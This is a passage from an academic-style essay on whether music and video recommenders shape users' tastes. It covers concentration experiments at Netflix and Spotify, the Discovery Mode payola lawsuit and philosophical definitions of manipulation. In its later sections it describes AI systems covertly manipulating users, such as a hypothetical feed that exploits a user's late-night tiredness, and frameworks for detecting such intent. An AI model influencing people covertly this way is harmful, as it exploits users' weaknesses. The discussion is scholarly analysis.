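If *a* and *b* are equal, they meet at 50 per cent. They meet at 35 if the service adapts three times as fast as she does, and at 65 if she adapts three times as fast as the service. When *b* is zero, the recommendations eventually match the taste she started with, as in the need-satisfaction account. Her taste ends up at the service's target when *a* is zero. The co-construction account therefore applies only if both *a* and *b* are well above zero.

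There is little doubt that users shape recommenders, since recommenders learn from what people do. The evidence that recommendations change what people like is much thinner. Porcaro and colleagues found hardly any change in openness to electronic music after four weeks, and the interview studies can't measure such changes. This claim, which the co-construction account shares with the manipulation account, is therefore the co-construction account's weakest point.

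### Joint but unequal

A second objection is that "jointly" makes the relationship sound fairer than it is. The Costa Ricans could protect a profile, but they had no say in whether Netflix divided its audience into individual profiles. They paid the same as Americans for a catalogue almost 30 per cent smaller. Even their feeling of control may have come partly from Netflix. The company has written that it wants members to be aware of how it adapts to their tastes, because this builds trust and encourages them to give more feedback.

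Airoldi and Rokka (2022) describe a long dispute in consumer research over whether digital platforms empower consumers or whether this power is an illusion that marketers maintain. They believe researchers can partly get past the dispute by examining how algorithms connect what people consume with what companies produce.

Defenders of co-construction can fairly answer that they never claimed users and platforms contribute equally. Siles and colleagues write of a platform trying to colonize its users, and the failure of Netflix's social features shows that such a platform doesn't always succeed. But anyone who says that a taste was jointly formed should also say how unequal the contributions were. In the model, meeting points of 35 and 65 per cent are both joint results. The company decides how fast its recommendations adapt, and so largely sets *a*. The listener can reduce *b* by finding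 music elsewhere, which is easier for someone with knowledgeable friends and free evenings than for someone who relies on the app.

The year-long test that could tell discovery from a preference shift, in which two groups hear different music and then try everything, could also provide evidence against co-construction. One random group would get recommendations tilted towards ambient music and the other towards jazz. Half of each group would also get a tool like Taste Profile that let them change their recommendations. If co-construction is right, the ambient and jazz groups should still choose different music at the end, but the difference should be smaller among people who had the tool. If the two groups chose alike, the recommendations would have had no lasting effect on taste. If they differed just as much with the tool as without it, listeners' efforts to steer the service would have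 had no effect on their final tastes.

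## What recommendations do to culture as a whole

Even a year-long experiment on individual listeners would miss some of recommenders' effects on culture. If a service sends a million people with different tastes to the same album, the album becomes a hit and other bands copy it, even if nobody's taste has changed. To study such effects, researchers look at how plays or sales are spread across a catalogue. They have argued for about twenty years over whether recommenders concentrate attention on a few hits, partly because they have measured different things.

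### Variety and overlap

A recommender can make each person's listening more varied while also making different people's listening more alike. Suppose Ana plays only a jazz album, Ben only a folk album and Cleo only a metal album. A recommender then suggests the same pop album to all three, and each of them adds it. Each person now plays two albums instead of one, but all three now have an album in common, whereas before they had none.

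| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Albums each | Overlap of any two | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | jazz | folk | metal | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| All add pop | jazz, pop | folk, pop | metal, pop | 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| All play the same two | jazz, pop | jazz, pop | jazz, pop | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |

The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each work's share of all plays. At first, each of the three albums has a third of the plays, so the index is 3 × (1/3)² = 0.33. Once everyone adds pop, the pop album has half the plays and the other three have a sixth each, so the index is still (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 0.33. If all three people play only jazz and pop, the index rises to 0.50.

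Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular works that would produce the same index, which is three in the first two rows and two in the last. The index doesn't change when everyone adds pop, even though the three listeners now have an album in common, so people can share more of their listening while the index stays the same.

### From the long tail to the rich getting richer

A shop with limited shelf space stocks what sells well, while an online store can list almost everything. In his 2006 book *The Long Tail*, the journalist Chris Anderson predicted that sales would therefore spread from hits to the many works that each sell only a few copies. He expected recommenders to help by leading people from familiar hits to niche works they didn't know.

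Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, explained why recommenders might make popular works even more dominant. A recommender that learns from past sales favours works that already sell, and its recommendations then increase their sales. This feedback loop is one source of popularity bias.

Their mathematical model has two products and a series of customers who each buy one. Suppose that 60 per cent of customers would choose album A without any prompting, and 40 per cent would choose album B. The store recommends whichever album has sold more so far, and 30 per cent of customers follow the recommendation whatever it is. The chance that the next customer buys A is then

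- 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72 while A is ahead
- 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 while B is ahead

If album A takes a lasting lead, it ends up with 72 per cent of sales, compared with 60 per cent without a recommender. But if album B gets a lucky start, it can become the lasting best-seller with 58 per cent, even though fewer people prefer it. This can't happen if fewer than one customer in six follows the recommendation, because A then eventually overtakes B. Nobody's taste changes in this model. Sales are slightly less concentrated when B wins (58 to 42) than they would be without a recommender (60 to 40), so low concentration doesn't guarantee that people are getting what they prefer.

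Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated larger markets with working recommenders. Some common designs made total sales more concentrated. This could happen even as each person's purchases became more varied, because the system led similar people to the same new products. But replacing a best-seller list with a recommender could make sales less concentrated, since the list favoured popular products even more.

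Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had already shown in 2006 that early luck can matter among real listeners. On their Music Lab website, more than 14,000 people could play 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw no popularity information. The researchers randomly divided the rest into eight "worlds", where they could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song.

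Visible download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, because different songs became the most popular in different worlds. Quality still had some influence. Songs that did very well among people who saw no counts rarely did badly when counts were shown, and the least liked songs rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. A record company that observed only one of these worlds might have concluded that the biggest hit there was simply what listeners wanted.

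Music Lab had no personalised recommendations, so it tested only the influence of visible popularity. That influence can also help niche products when people's preferences vary, as Tucker and Zhang found in a 2011 field experiment cited in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*.

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested recommenders with 1.1 million customers of a large North American online retailer. Some customers saw recommendations based on what other people had bought or viewed, and others saw none. Recommendations made sales more concentrated across a wide range of products, and those based on purchases had a larger effect than those based on views. Even so, some customers explored new kinds of product, but similar customers explored the same ones.

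In an experiment covering 82,290 products of many kinds, niche products sold more copies with recommendations, but hits gained even more. Suppose that recommendations raise a hit's sales from 100 to 130 and an obscure product's from 10 to 11. The obscure product sells 10 per cent more, but its share of sales falls from 9.1 to 7.8 per cent. Its maker may be pleased with the recommender even as the market becomes more concentrated. Because the experiment covered so many kinds of products, its results may not hold for films or music in particular.

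### Spotify's narrower listeners

In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), Holtz, Carterette and colleagues report an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, every user in the experiment saw a row of ten "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home page. Half saw podcasts that an algorithm picked based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their age group, sex and country.

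Personalised suggestions increased podcast plays by 29 per cent. The whole increase came from people who would otherwise not have tried a podcast. Among people who played any podcasts, each person's listening covered a narrower range of categories, such as comedy or true crime. Average entropy, a measure of this range, was 11.5 per cent lower with personalised suggestions. Entropy is zero for someone who plays only one category, 0.33 for someone who splits her plays 90 to 10 between two, and 0.69 for someone who splits them evenly.

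Listeners also became less alike. With personalised suggestions, each person's mix of categories was on average 6 per cent further from the group's average mix. This is the reverse of what happened to Ana, Ben and Cleo, because each person's listening became narrower and overlapped less with other people's. But the comparison made this result likely, since without personalised suggestions all 25-year-old women in Spain, for example, would have seen the same ten popular podcasts.

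The suggestions also seemed to affect what people played from other parts of the app, where entropy was 3.3 per cent lower. Holtz and colleagues think this suggests that personalised recommendations could change preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast on the home page and later returned to it through their library. The effects also shrank quickly after the experiment ended, and some disappeared, which is what we would expect if the suggestions had steered people's choices without changing their tastes. These results are only weak evidence about longer exposure, because the row of suggestions vanished as soon as someone played or followed any podcast. Spotify also varied how many podcasts it showed on the home page in the following months.

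In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analyzed the listening records of more than 100 million users. They placed songs on a kind of map, based on which songs appeared together in playlists, and measured how widely each person's listening spread across it. By this measure, someone who plays funk and Gregorian chant listens more diversely than someone who plays two Beatles songs.

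Anderson and colleagues found that almost all Spotify users played more varied music when they searched for it or chose it from their own or other users' collections than when Spotify picked it for them. People whose listening became more varied over a year also tended to rely less on Spotify's picks. But people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and explore on their own when they don't, so the researchers don't claim that the algorithms made anyone's listening narrower. They also counted playlists made by Spotify's human editors as Spotify's picks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

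In the study, among Spotify users who played similar amounts of music, those with the most varied listening were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave within a year than those with the least varied. Among users of the free service, those with the most varied listening were up to 35 points more likely to subscribe. If variety causes loyalty, recommendations that narrow people's listening could cost Spotify money. Alternatively, enthusiastic music fans may both explore more and stay longer.

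### Sixty days of updates at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* tests what happens when a good recommender gets better. From February to April 2025, Netflix ran an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers. For 60 days, one group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. These were routine changes, such as new training methods and different weights for plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings. None aimed to promote titles of a particular level of popularity.

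The researchers, all of whom worked for Netflix, divided titles by number of plays into the top 5 per cent ("superstars"), the next 45 per cent (the "middle tail") and the bottom 50 per cent (the "long tail"). With the updates, recommendations and plays shifted from superstars to the middle tail, while the long tail's share barely changed. The Herfindahl index, which measures concentration, fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays. If attention had initially been as concentrated as it would be among 100 equally popular titles, these falls would be equivalent to increasing the number of titles to about 106 for recommendations and 101 for plays.

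The researchers explain this with a model in which the recommender suggests a hit when it has too little information about what a viewer would like best. Suppose that, out of 1,000 viewers, 600 would like a hit best, 300 a moderately popular drama and 100 an obscure documentary. The recommender identifies half of the viewers who would like the drama best and a tenth of those who would like the documentary best, and it recommends the hit to everyone else. After an update, it identifies 60 per cent of the drama group and 12 per cent of the documentary group.

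| Title | Viewers it suits best | Recommendations before | Recommendations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 600 | 840 | 808 |
| Drama | 300 | 150 | 180 |
| Documentary | 100 | 10 | 12 |

In this example, the Herfindahl index for recommendations falls by about 6 per cent, and most of the benefit goes to the drama. This fits the earlier finding by Zielnicki and colleagues that targeting helps moderately popular titles most. After the update, 208 of the 400 people who would be happier with another title are still recommended the hit.

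Subscribers with the updated system watched for 0.37 per cent longer, started 1.2 per cent more titles and watched on 0.21 per cent more days. These gains are small, but they came from only two months of routine work. The increase in viewing days was about a twentieth of the loss Zielnicki and colleagues estimated for Netflix if it went back to matrix factorisation.

It is less clear whether people liked what they watched more than before. The number of titles they watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes on the first day, depending on the threshold, rose by 1.3 per cent. They also gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings. But they started more titles as well, so the average title did about as well as before. The proportion of titles that people watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the proportion they rated positively, while the proportions for 15 and 45 minutes didn't measurably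 change.

The new recommendations may have led people to start extra titles that appealed to them only moderately, which would have lowered the average even if other choices improved. The researchers tried to allow for this but still couldn't tell whether the matches had become better or worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence that improvements to this recommender spread viewing over more titles and helped people find more to watch, but not that each choice suited them better.

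### Better than what?

The Netflix experiment compares two recommenders, so it can't show whether recommendations make viewing more or less concentrated than it would be without any. Suppose the index for plays was 0.0100 with the frozen system and 0.0099 with the updated one. Without recommendations, it might be 0.0080, in which case both systems concentrate viewing, or 0.0150, in which case both spread it out. The Spotify podcast experiment has the same problem, because a list of what is popular in someone's age group is also a kind of recommendation.

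Much of the apparent disagreement between studies may come from differences in these baselines, in the algorithms, and in how researchers measured variety.

| Study | Evidence | Compared with | Each person's variety | All users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleder and Hosanagar | Model and simulation | No recommender | Can rise | Sales can become more concentrated |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Experiment | No recommender | Sometimes rises | Sales become more concentrated |
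| Holtz and colleagues | Experiment | Popular podcasts | Falls | Listeners become less alike |
| *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* | Experiment | An older version of the recommender | More titles each | Viewing becomes less concentrated |

Even without a recommender, a service with thousands of titles has to put something on its home page. It could list them alphabetically, let editors choose or show the best-sellers, and each method would favour different works. In the earlier Netflix simulations by Zielnicki and colleagues, a popularity list made viewing more concentrated than personal recommendations did. Anyone who says that recommenders make culture more uniform should therefore say which alternative they have in mind.

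### What creators make

All these experiments treated the catalogue as fixed. A film can take years to make, so a 60-day test can't show how studios respond to a new recommender. Over a longer period, a recommender could affect culture more by changing what gets made than by changing what people choose from the existing catalogue.

Suppose a film needs 200,000 viewers to be worth making, and 500,000 subscribers would enjoy it. If the recommender can find only 30 per cent of them, the film reaches 150,000 people and a sensible studio turns it down. If the recommender finds 45 per cent, the film reaches 225,000 and becomes worth making. A film with the same budget that only 50,000 people would enjoy isn't worth making, however good the recommender is.

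The Netflix researchers argue that better recommendations make moderately popular titles a better investment. They cite a 2023 study by Benner and Waldfogel, which found that such medium-budget films continued to be made, and a 2025 study of the German book market by Lüke, which found that moderately popular books make up a larger part of online bookshops than of physical ones. Both findings fit the argument, but they don't show how much recommenders contributed, because streaming and online selling changed much else, including the cost of distribution.

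Creators might also imitate whatever the system already promotes, as Penning feared studios would. In Pelly's account, musicians made tracks to suit Spotify's mood playlists, but Spotify commissioned and paid for those tracks, so the case is weak evidence of how independent musicians respond to an algorithm.

Di Matteo and Sacco (2026), in *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, model how recommendations, social pressure and the music industry might interact over a longer period. In their simulation, each encounter with music changes a listener's taste, depending on how she balances the comfort of the familiar against the reward of something new. The simulation produces four main predictions:

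- Once algorithms control more than a certain share of what people hear, the variety of their listening drops sharply.
- The institutions that decide which music gets a hearing affect how far the winners dominate.
- Cultural capital, meaning the knowledge and habits that people gain from their upbringing and education, protects listeners from becoming more alike.
- Where algorithms choose much of the music and people tend to conform, the music on offer also becomes much less varied.

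Di Matteo and Sacco compare their framework with the music markets of Italy, Brazil, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Their Italian case centres on the Sanremo festival, a televised song contest. The comparison can show whether the framework plausibly describes these markets, but it can't isolate the effect of algorithms, because the countries also differ in language, history and broadcasting. The sharp drop in variety is therefore a prediction of the model, and nobody has measured such a threshold in a real market.

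Their most important argument is that people get used to what is available. If a market offers mostly formulaic songs, listeners may learn to like them, and high streaming figures will then seem to show that the market serves them well. Knight's model leads to a similar problem for a single listener. If either is right, we can't tell from data on what people play whether they would have been happier in a more varied musical culture. But this conclusion depends on tastes adapting in this way, and there is still little evidence from real listeners that they do.

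### Measuring what people have in common

Less concentration isn't always better for a culture, because people also value having seen the same films as their neighbours. Public broadcasters such as the BBC have long tried to give a whole country shared experiences. In *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) propose measuring this kind of shared experience with "commonality", the probability that every user becomes familiar with a chosen category of works, such as films by female directors or music from outside the West.

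They first estimate each user's familiarity with the category, which is the share of its works that she is likely to see in her recommendations. Suppose the category contains two films, which the system ranks first and third for her, and she has a 50 per cent chance of stopping after each title. She then has a three-quarters chance of stopping before third place and seeing only one of the films, and a one-quarter chance of seeing both. Her familiarity is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

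Commonality is calculated by multiplying all users' familiarity scores together. If three people each score 0.5, the result is 0.125. If they score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but commonality falls to 0.045. It is zero if even one person has no chance of seeing anything in the category. A service therefore can't score well by recommending Nigerian films only to people who already watch them. In tests on film, music and book data, commonality did not track existing measures of accuracy, diversity or fairness, so it adds information they miss.

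One objection is that somebody has to choose the categories, and a committee that decides which films everyone should see could easily impose its own taste or politics on people who never asked for its help. Ferraro and colleagues would give the job to human editors who answer to "value communities", groups of people who share an interest in a kind of culture and know a lot about it. They expect these communities to argue among themselves and the editors' choices to change over time.

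This is better than leaving the decision to a few engineers, but it only partly answers the objection. Jazz enthusiasts may be good judges of which jazz records deserve a wider audience, but they have no special authority to decide whether everyone should hear more jazz or more country music. Ordinary recommenders involve such choices too. When a company decides how much a share counts compared with a like, it affects which works millions of people see, usually without telling them.

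The measure counts a work as familiar to users once it appears in their recommendations, so a service could score well by showing everyone films that nobody plays. It is also based on the assumption that all users start with the same background, although some viewers may already know a film that is new to others.

### A changed culture with unchanged tastes

In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, people's choices became more alike while their tastes stayed the same. In the models by Fleder and Hosanagar and the Netflix researchers, sales or viewing across a whole market can also become more or less concentrated with no change in anyone's taste. The Netflix experiment gives the need-satisfaction account some support, since people watched more when the system relied less on hits, though their choices didn't clearly suit them better.

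Supporters of the manipulation account need evidence that recommendations influenced individual people and that this influence was wrongful. Neither the concentration of sales at the retailer Lee and Hosanagar studied nor the spread of viewing at Netflix provides this. Popularity bias can arise because a system has more data on hits, without anyone trying to change what people want or gaining from the change.

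On the co-construction account, a listener and her service shape her taste together, and these studies suggest that other users also take part. What Ana hears depends partly on what Ben and Cleo have played, as the eight Music Lab worlds showed in a simpler form. The podcast experiment gives little sign that such influence lasts, at least after two weeks, but it could last longer if it changes what creators make. If musicians stop making a style because the system rarely recommends it, new listeners will have fewer chances to acquire a taste for it, and switching off the recommender will not immediately bring the music back.

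## When shaping a taste counts as manipulation

Proof that a recommender had changed what its users like would not settle whether it had manipulated them. Parents, teachers, friends and critics change people's tastes all the time, and people are often grateful to them. As Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, no plausible idea of autonomy requires a person to be free of every outside influence. Critics of recommenders therefore need a way to tell wrongful influence from the ordinary kind. Four cases help to compare the criteria they have proposed:

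- A radio DJ plays a free jazz record every Sunday night for two years. Listeners complain at first, but he explains what he hears in each record, and many of them come to love the music.
- A video feed learns from a user's behaviour that she finds prank videos hard to stop watching after midnight, when she is tired and wants to sleep. It shows her more of them at that hour. No engineer knows about this, and after a year she looks for prank videos in the daytime too.
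- Spotify's Discovery Mode promotes songs whose owners accept lower royalties.
- Spotify's mood playlists contain the cheaply licensed music that Pelly described.

The DJ and the feed are invented. The other two cases are real, and some of the facts are in dispute.

### Discovery Mode and the payola lawsuit

Artists and labels choose which songs to enter in Discovery Mode, and Spotify's algorithms become more likely to play those songs in certain places. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists these places as Spotify Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of personalised mix. Spotify charges nothing in advance but keeps 30 per cent of the recording royalties from plays there, and it takes no commission on plays elsewhere. A personalised playlist has the words "Made for" and the listener's username under its title.

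A song that earns $1,000 in recording royalties from Spotify Radio would earn $700 from the same plays in Discovery Mode, so it would need about 43 per cent more Radio plays for its owner to break even. One band that signs up may well get those extra plays, but if every band signs up, none gains an advantage and all earn 30 per cent less from their Radio plays. Members of the House Judiciary Committee (2021) of the US Congress warned Spotify about such a "race to the bottom" while the company was testing the feature.

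In November 2025 a New York subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify over what she called "modern payola", after the old practice of secretly paying radio stations to play a record. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*, Capolongo said that she had long preferred music outside the mainstream, but that Spotify gave her Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. She argued that undisclosed commercial deals shaped recommendations that Spotify marketed as personal. AllHipHop's *Spotify Denies Payola Allegations In New Class Action* reports Spotify's reply that Discovery Mode is transparent and that many independent musicians use it. Capolongo's experience is weak evidence about Discovery Mode, because a recommender with ordinary popularity bias might have played her the same three artists.

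No court has decided who is right. On 30 April 2026 a federal judge sent the case to private arbitration because Capolongo had accepted Spotify's terms of use. The judge also permanently dismissed her attempt to sue on behalf of other subscribers. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* notes that the judge enforced the terms without ruling on whether Discovery Mode is lawful. *Spotify Payola Class Action* (Levine, 2026) confirmed in July that there was no settlement for subscribers to claim. Capolongo had sought only about $5 to $21 for herself, and few people would go through arbitration for that.

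A state investigation could get further. In April 2026, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas AG accuses music platforms of accepting bribes to promote artists* reports that he is looking for undisclosed financial arrangements that improve a song's visibility, playlist placement or ranking. The law firm Benesch advises that the authorities may not have to prove that a company intended to deceive anyone or that any listener relied on what it said.

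### Cheap music on mood playlists

In Discovery Mode, musicians give up some of their royalties to get more plays. With Perfect Fit Content, a programme Pelly also covers in her book *Mood Machine* (2025), production companies supply cheaper tracks for mood playlists, filling places that might have gone to other musicians.

Pelly has good evidence that the programme existed. The main dispute is whether Spotify pressed its editors to use such tracks, as her sources say and the company denies. When journalists accused Spotify in 2017 of filling playlists with "fake artists", it said it had never created any and paid royalties on everything it put on a playlist. This is consistent with Pelly's point that outside companies made the music and that it cost Spotify less. Capolongo's lawsuit is about Discovery Mode, but the Texas investigation is broad enough to cover deals like these too.

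### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make them. "Covertly" means that the person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily find out about it. Persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which takes away their other options, are both usually done openly.

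One of their examples closely resembles the late-night feed. A psychiatrist can advertise on a health website without manipulating anyone, but it would be manipulative to show the ad only to people suspected of having depression, at the times of day when they were likely to feel worst. The feed also picks the hour when its user is least able to resist. The main difference is that nobody at the company chose to exploit her tiredness.

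The DJ might be manipulating his listeners even though they know what he is playing and why, because they may not realize that repetition alone could be winning them over. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria may be manipulating its customers if it puts healthy food at eye level to get them to choose it, because this relies on a bias the customers don't notice. They add that the benefits can sometimes justify manipulation, although it always does some harm to autonomy. The DJ could remove most of the doubt by telling his listeners that they may need to hear the music ten times before they enjoy it.

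Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In another of Klenk's examples, a Twitter user believes that the algorithm favours posts designed to provoke her, and still ends up angrier.

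If manipulation had to be hidden, the late-night feed would stop manipulating its user once she read an article about how it worked, even if she kept watching until two. Klenk also worries that governments would then find it easier to educate the public than to restrain companies. Susser and colleagues would describe an influence that the target has noticed as an attempt at manipulation, but "attempt" is an odd word here because the feed still keeps her awake.

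### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, proposes an alternative called the indifference view, in which a manipulator wants to produce some effect and chooses a method without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to go along. On this view, a politician who gives voters good arguments only because good arguments win votes is still manipulating them. Software is judged by its function, so nobody has to prove that an engineer meant harm. YouTube's "watch next" system picks whatever serves its goal, whether or not this gives the viewer a reason to watch.

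The DJ does well on this view because he explains the music. But the reasons for liking a record are mostly in the record itself, and playing it is often the best way to reveal them. A recommender also reveals them whenever it plays someone a wonderful song, but it chooses the song by predicting a response, whereas the DJ chose the record because he thought his listeners could learn to hear what was good about it.

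On the indifference view, almost any recommender built to maximize engagement would count as manipulative, including one that only ever found people films they loved. Klenk acknowledges a similar risk of the view being too broad when applied to generative AI. He doesn't regard manipulation as wrong by definition, since parents often have to influence small children who can't yet follow their reasons. But then a recommender can be manipulative in Klenk's sense without anyone having a good reason to change it.

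### Four marks of manipulation by AI systems

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four marks of manipulation:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person improves the system's results in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve its goal.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
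- **Harm:** she would have been better off without the influence.

They don't combine these marks into a single definition because each has its own problems. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Requiring intent rules out accidents, such as a harmful video that a feed shows once while exploring, but researchers don't agree on how to detect intent in software.

One approach Carroll and colleagues discuss is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. Suppose the late-night user starts going to bed at ten. If the feed begins to offer her prank videos at half past nine, it is probably responding to her tiredness rather than to the clock. Even this wouldn't show that the system was planning to change her taste, because a recommender that only predicted her next click would do the same.

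Carroll and colleagues agree with Susser and colleagues that manipulation is covert. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows about it but doesn't accept it. Klenk's angry Twitter user fits neither description well, since nobody is forcing her to read the posts.

Harm matters most to users and is the hardest to agree on. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that software that puts maths exercises in a helpful order would then count as manipulation, because it is meant to change what students believe.

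*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the concepts of incentive, intent and covertness to the European Union's law on AI, which prohibits some "purposefully" manipulative techniques. The ban took effect in February 2025 and applies only where a technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A new taste in music would rarely meet that standard, though a feed that ruined someone's health by depriving them of sleep conceivably might.

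### Whether people endorse their own tastes

Other criteria are based on a person's attitude to her own desires. In Frankfurt's best-known example, an addict takes a drug while wishing he didn't want it. The late-night user resembles him if she wishes she didn't want another prank video. If she is glad to have the habit, Frankfurt's test gives no reason to object to it, however she acquired it.

Bonicalzi and colleagues contrast this with views on which an autonomous person must also be able to respond to good reasons. A user with an early flight, for example, should be able to put the phone down. If she can't, she lacks autonomy on these views, even if she is happy to keep scrolling. But somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason, and in matters of taste that person may simply be looking down on what others enjoy.

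A case devised by the philosopher Alfred Mele shows why endorsing a desire is not enough to rule out manipulation. Ann is devoted to philosophy and works at it constantly. Her colleague Beth has other interests, until brainwashers working for their university secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her desire to do philosophy as fully as Ann does, yet most people would say that the brainwashers wronged her.

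John Christman, another philosopher, therefore added a condition about how a desire forms. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted the process that formed it had she been paying attention, and if that process didn't damage her ability to reflect. Beth would presumably have resisted, whereas the DJ's listeners knew what was happening and kept tuning in.

*Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser and colleagues, that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. On that view, critics who say that recommenders reduce autonomy need evidence that users became less autonomous, as well as evidence that they were manipulated.

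### Wanting only what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examined people who stop wanting what they can't have. The title comes from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called the resulting wants adaptive preferences. They form without the person noticing, unlike wants that people deliberately change to be content with what they have.

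Elster also distinguished adaptive preferences from tastes that people learn through experience. Someone who prefers the country after living in both the city and the country has compared the two, but someone who has never been able to leave the country may prefer it only because she can't move to the city, and may change her mind once she can. A recommender could test for this in music by making a missing style easy to find again and checking whether listeners who said they didn't care for it begin to want it.

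Elster's idea of sour grapes fits recommenders only loosely, because a streaming listener can search for almost anything, including music she seldom sees. It applies better to a whole culture in which musicians have stopped making a style because nobody was hearing it. Elster also warned against inferring manipulation from benefit. Rulers gain when their subjects are resigned, but the subjects may have resigned themselves only to make life more bearable. Similarly, Spotify's profit from cheap ambient music doesn't show that Spotify made anyone like it.

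### When the judge changes too

Suppose a listener who despises background music spends three years with a mood playlist and ends up preferring it to everything else. Another listener despises free jazz, hears a DJ play it every Sunday for two years, and ends up loving it. Both would have objected at the start to this change in their taste, but both now approve of it.

Each listener would call the change in her taste bad if asked beforehand and good if asked afterwards. A successful change of taste also changes the standards by which she judges it, so we can't tell from her approval whether her taste was improved or merely replaced. So it matters whether the recommender shifted her preferences or helped her discover a liking she already had. If she discovered it, she has learned something by her old standards as well as her new ones.

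One proposed solution is to ask people about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin, in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of a guilty pleasure, which a person enjoys but wishes she didn't. People can also wish they liked something they don't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them because he feels he is missing out. People also have preferences about how their tastes change, and may welcome a taste they acquire through study but resent the same taste if someone instilled it without their noticing.

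Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask for that person's consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account. They also suggest asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change.

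Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the objection that a system could change the meta-preferences first. A service might persuade someone that serious listening is pretentious, and she would then happily consent to easier music. Companies also have a conflict of interest when users want to spend less time with them, and there may be some wishes that a company shouldn't respect. People may have no opinion about a style they have never heard.

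Users' preferences about how a service shapes their taste are a more promising test for manipulation than their preferences about the taste that results. A listener can't know in advance whether she will be glad to love free jazz, but she can know whether she wants a service to surprise her, to keep recommending something she has skipped twice, or to take advantage of her when she is tired. These preferences could change too, but she can form them without judging a taste she doesn't yet have.

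### What would have happened naturally

The other solution is to compare a person's new taste with the taste she would have developed without the influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did this in their simulation by using random recommendations to estimate how tastes would drift naturally. This avoids treating every change as harmful. Ashton and Franklin like the aim but object to the method because it ignores whether the user welcomes the change.

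Carroll and colleagues mention random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all as possible baselines. They also doubt that natural drift is always good, since people left to themselves might become more polarised.

Taste in music is a less political example. Suppose 30 per cent of what a woman plays at 25 is by artists new to her. Without recommendations this would fall to 10 per cent by 50, but with them it falls only to 25 per cent. The recommender has kept her closer to where she began, and 15 percentage points away from where she would have drifted naturally. Most people would probably consider that a benefit, so distance from natural drift measures how much influence a recommender had, but not whether the influence was wrong.

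### Recommendations as a mirror

Brown thinks recommenders can both help and hinder people who want to be authentic, which in Brown's account involves understanding which desires they endorse and acting on them. Recommenders make it harder to act on those desires by relying on behaviour that is a poor guide to what people want on reflection. Brown cites an experiment in which people could set limits on their own phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set limits and kept them to the end, and the experiment cut average screen time by 16 per cent, or 22 minutes a day.

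Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on algorithms for self-knowledge give up responsibility for making up their own minds. Brown replies that the recommendations led House to ask a question about her sexuality, which she then answered herself.

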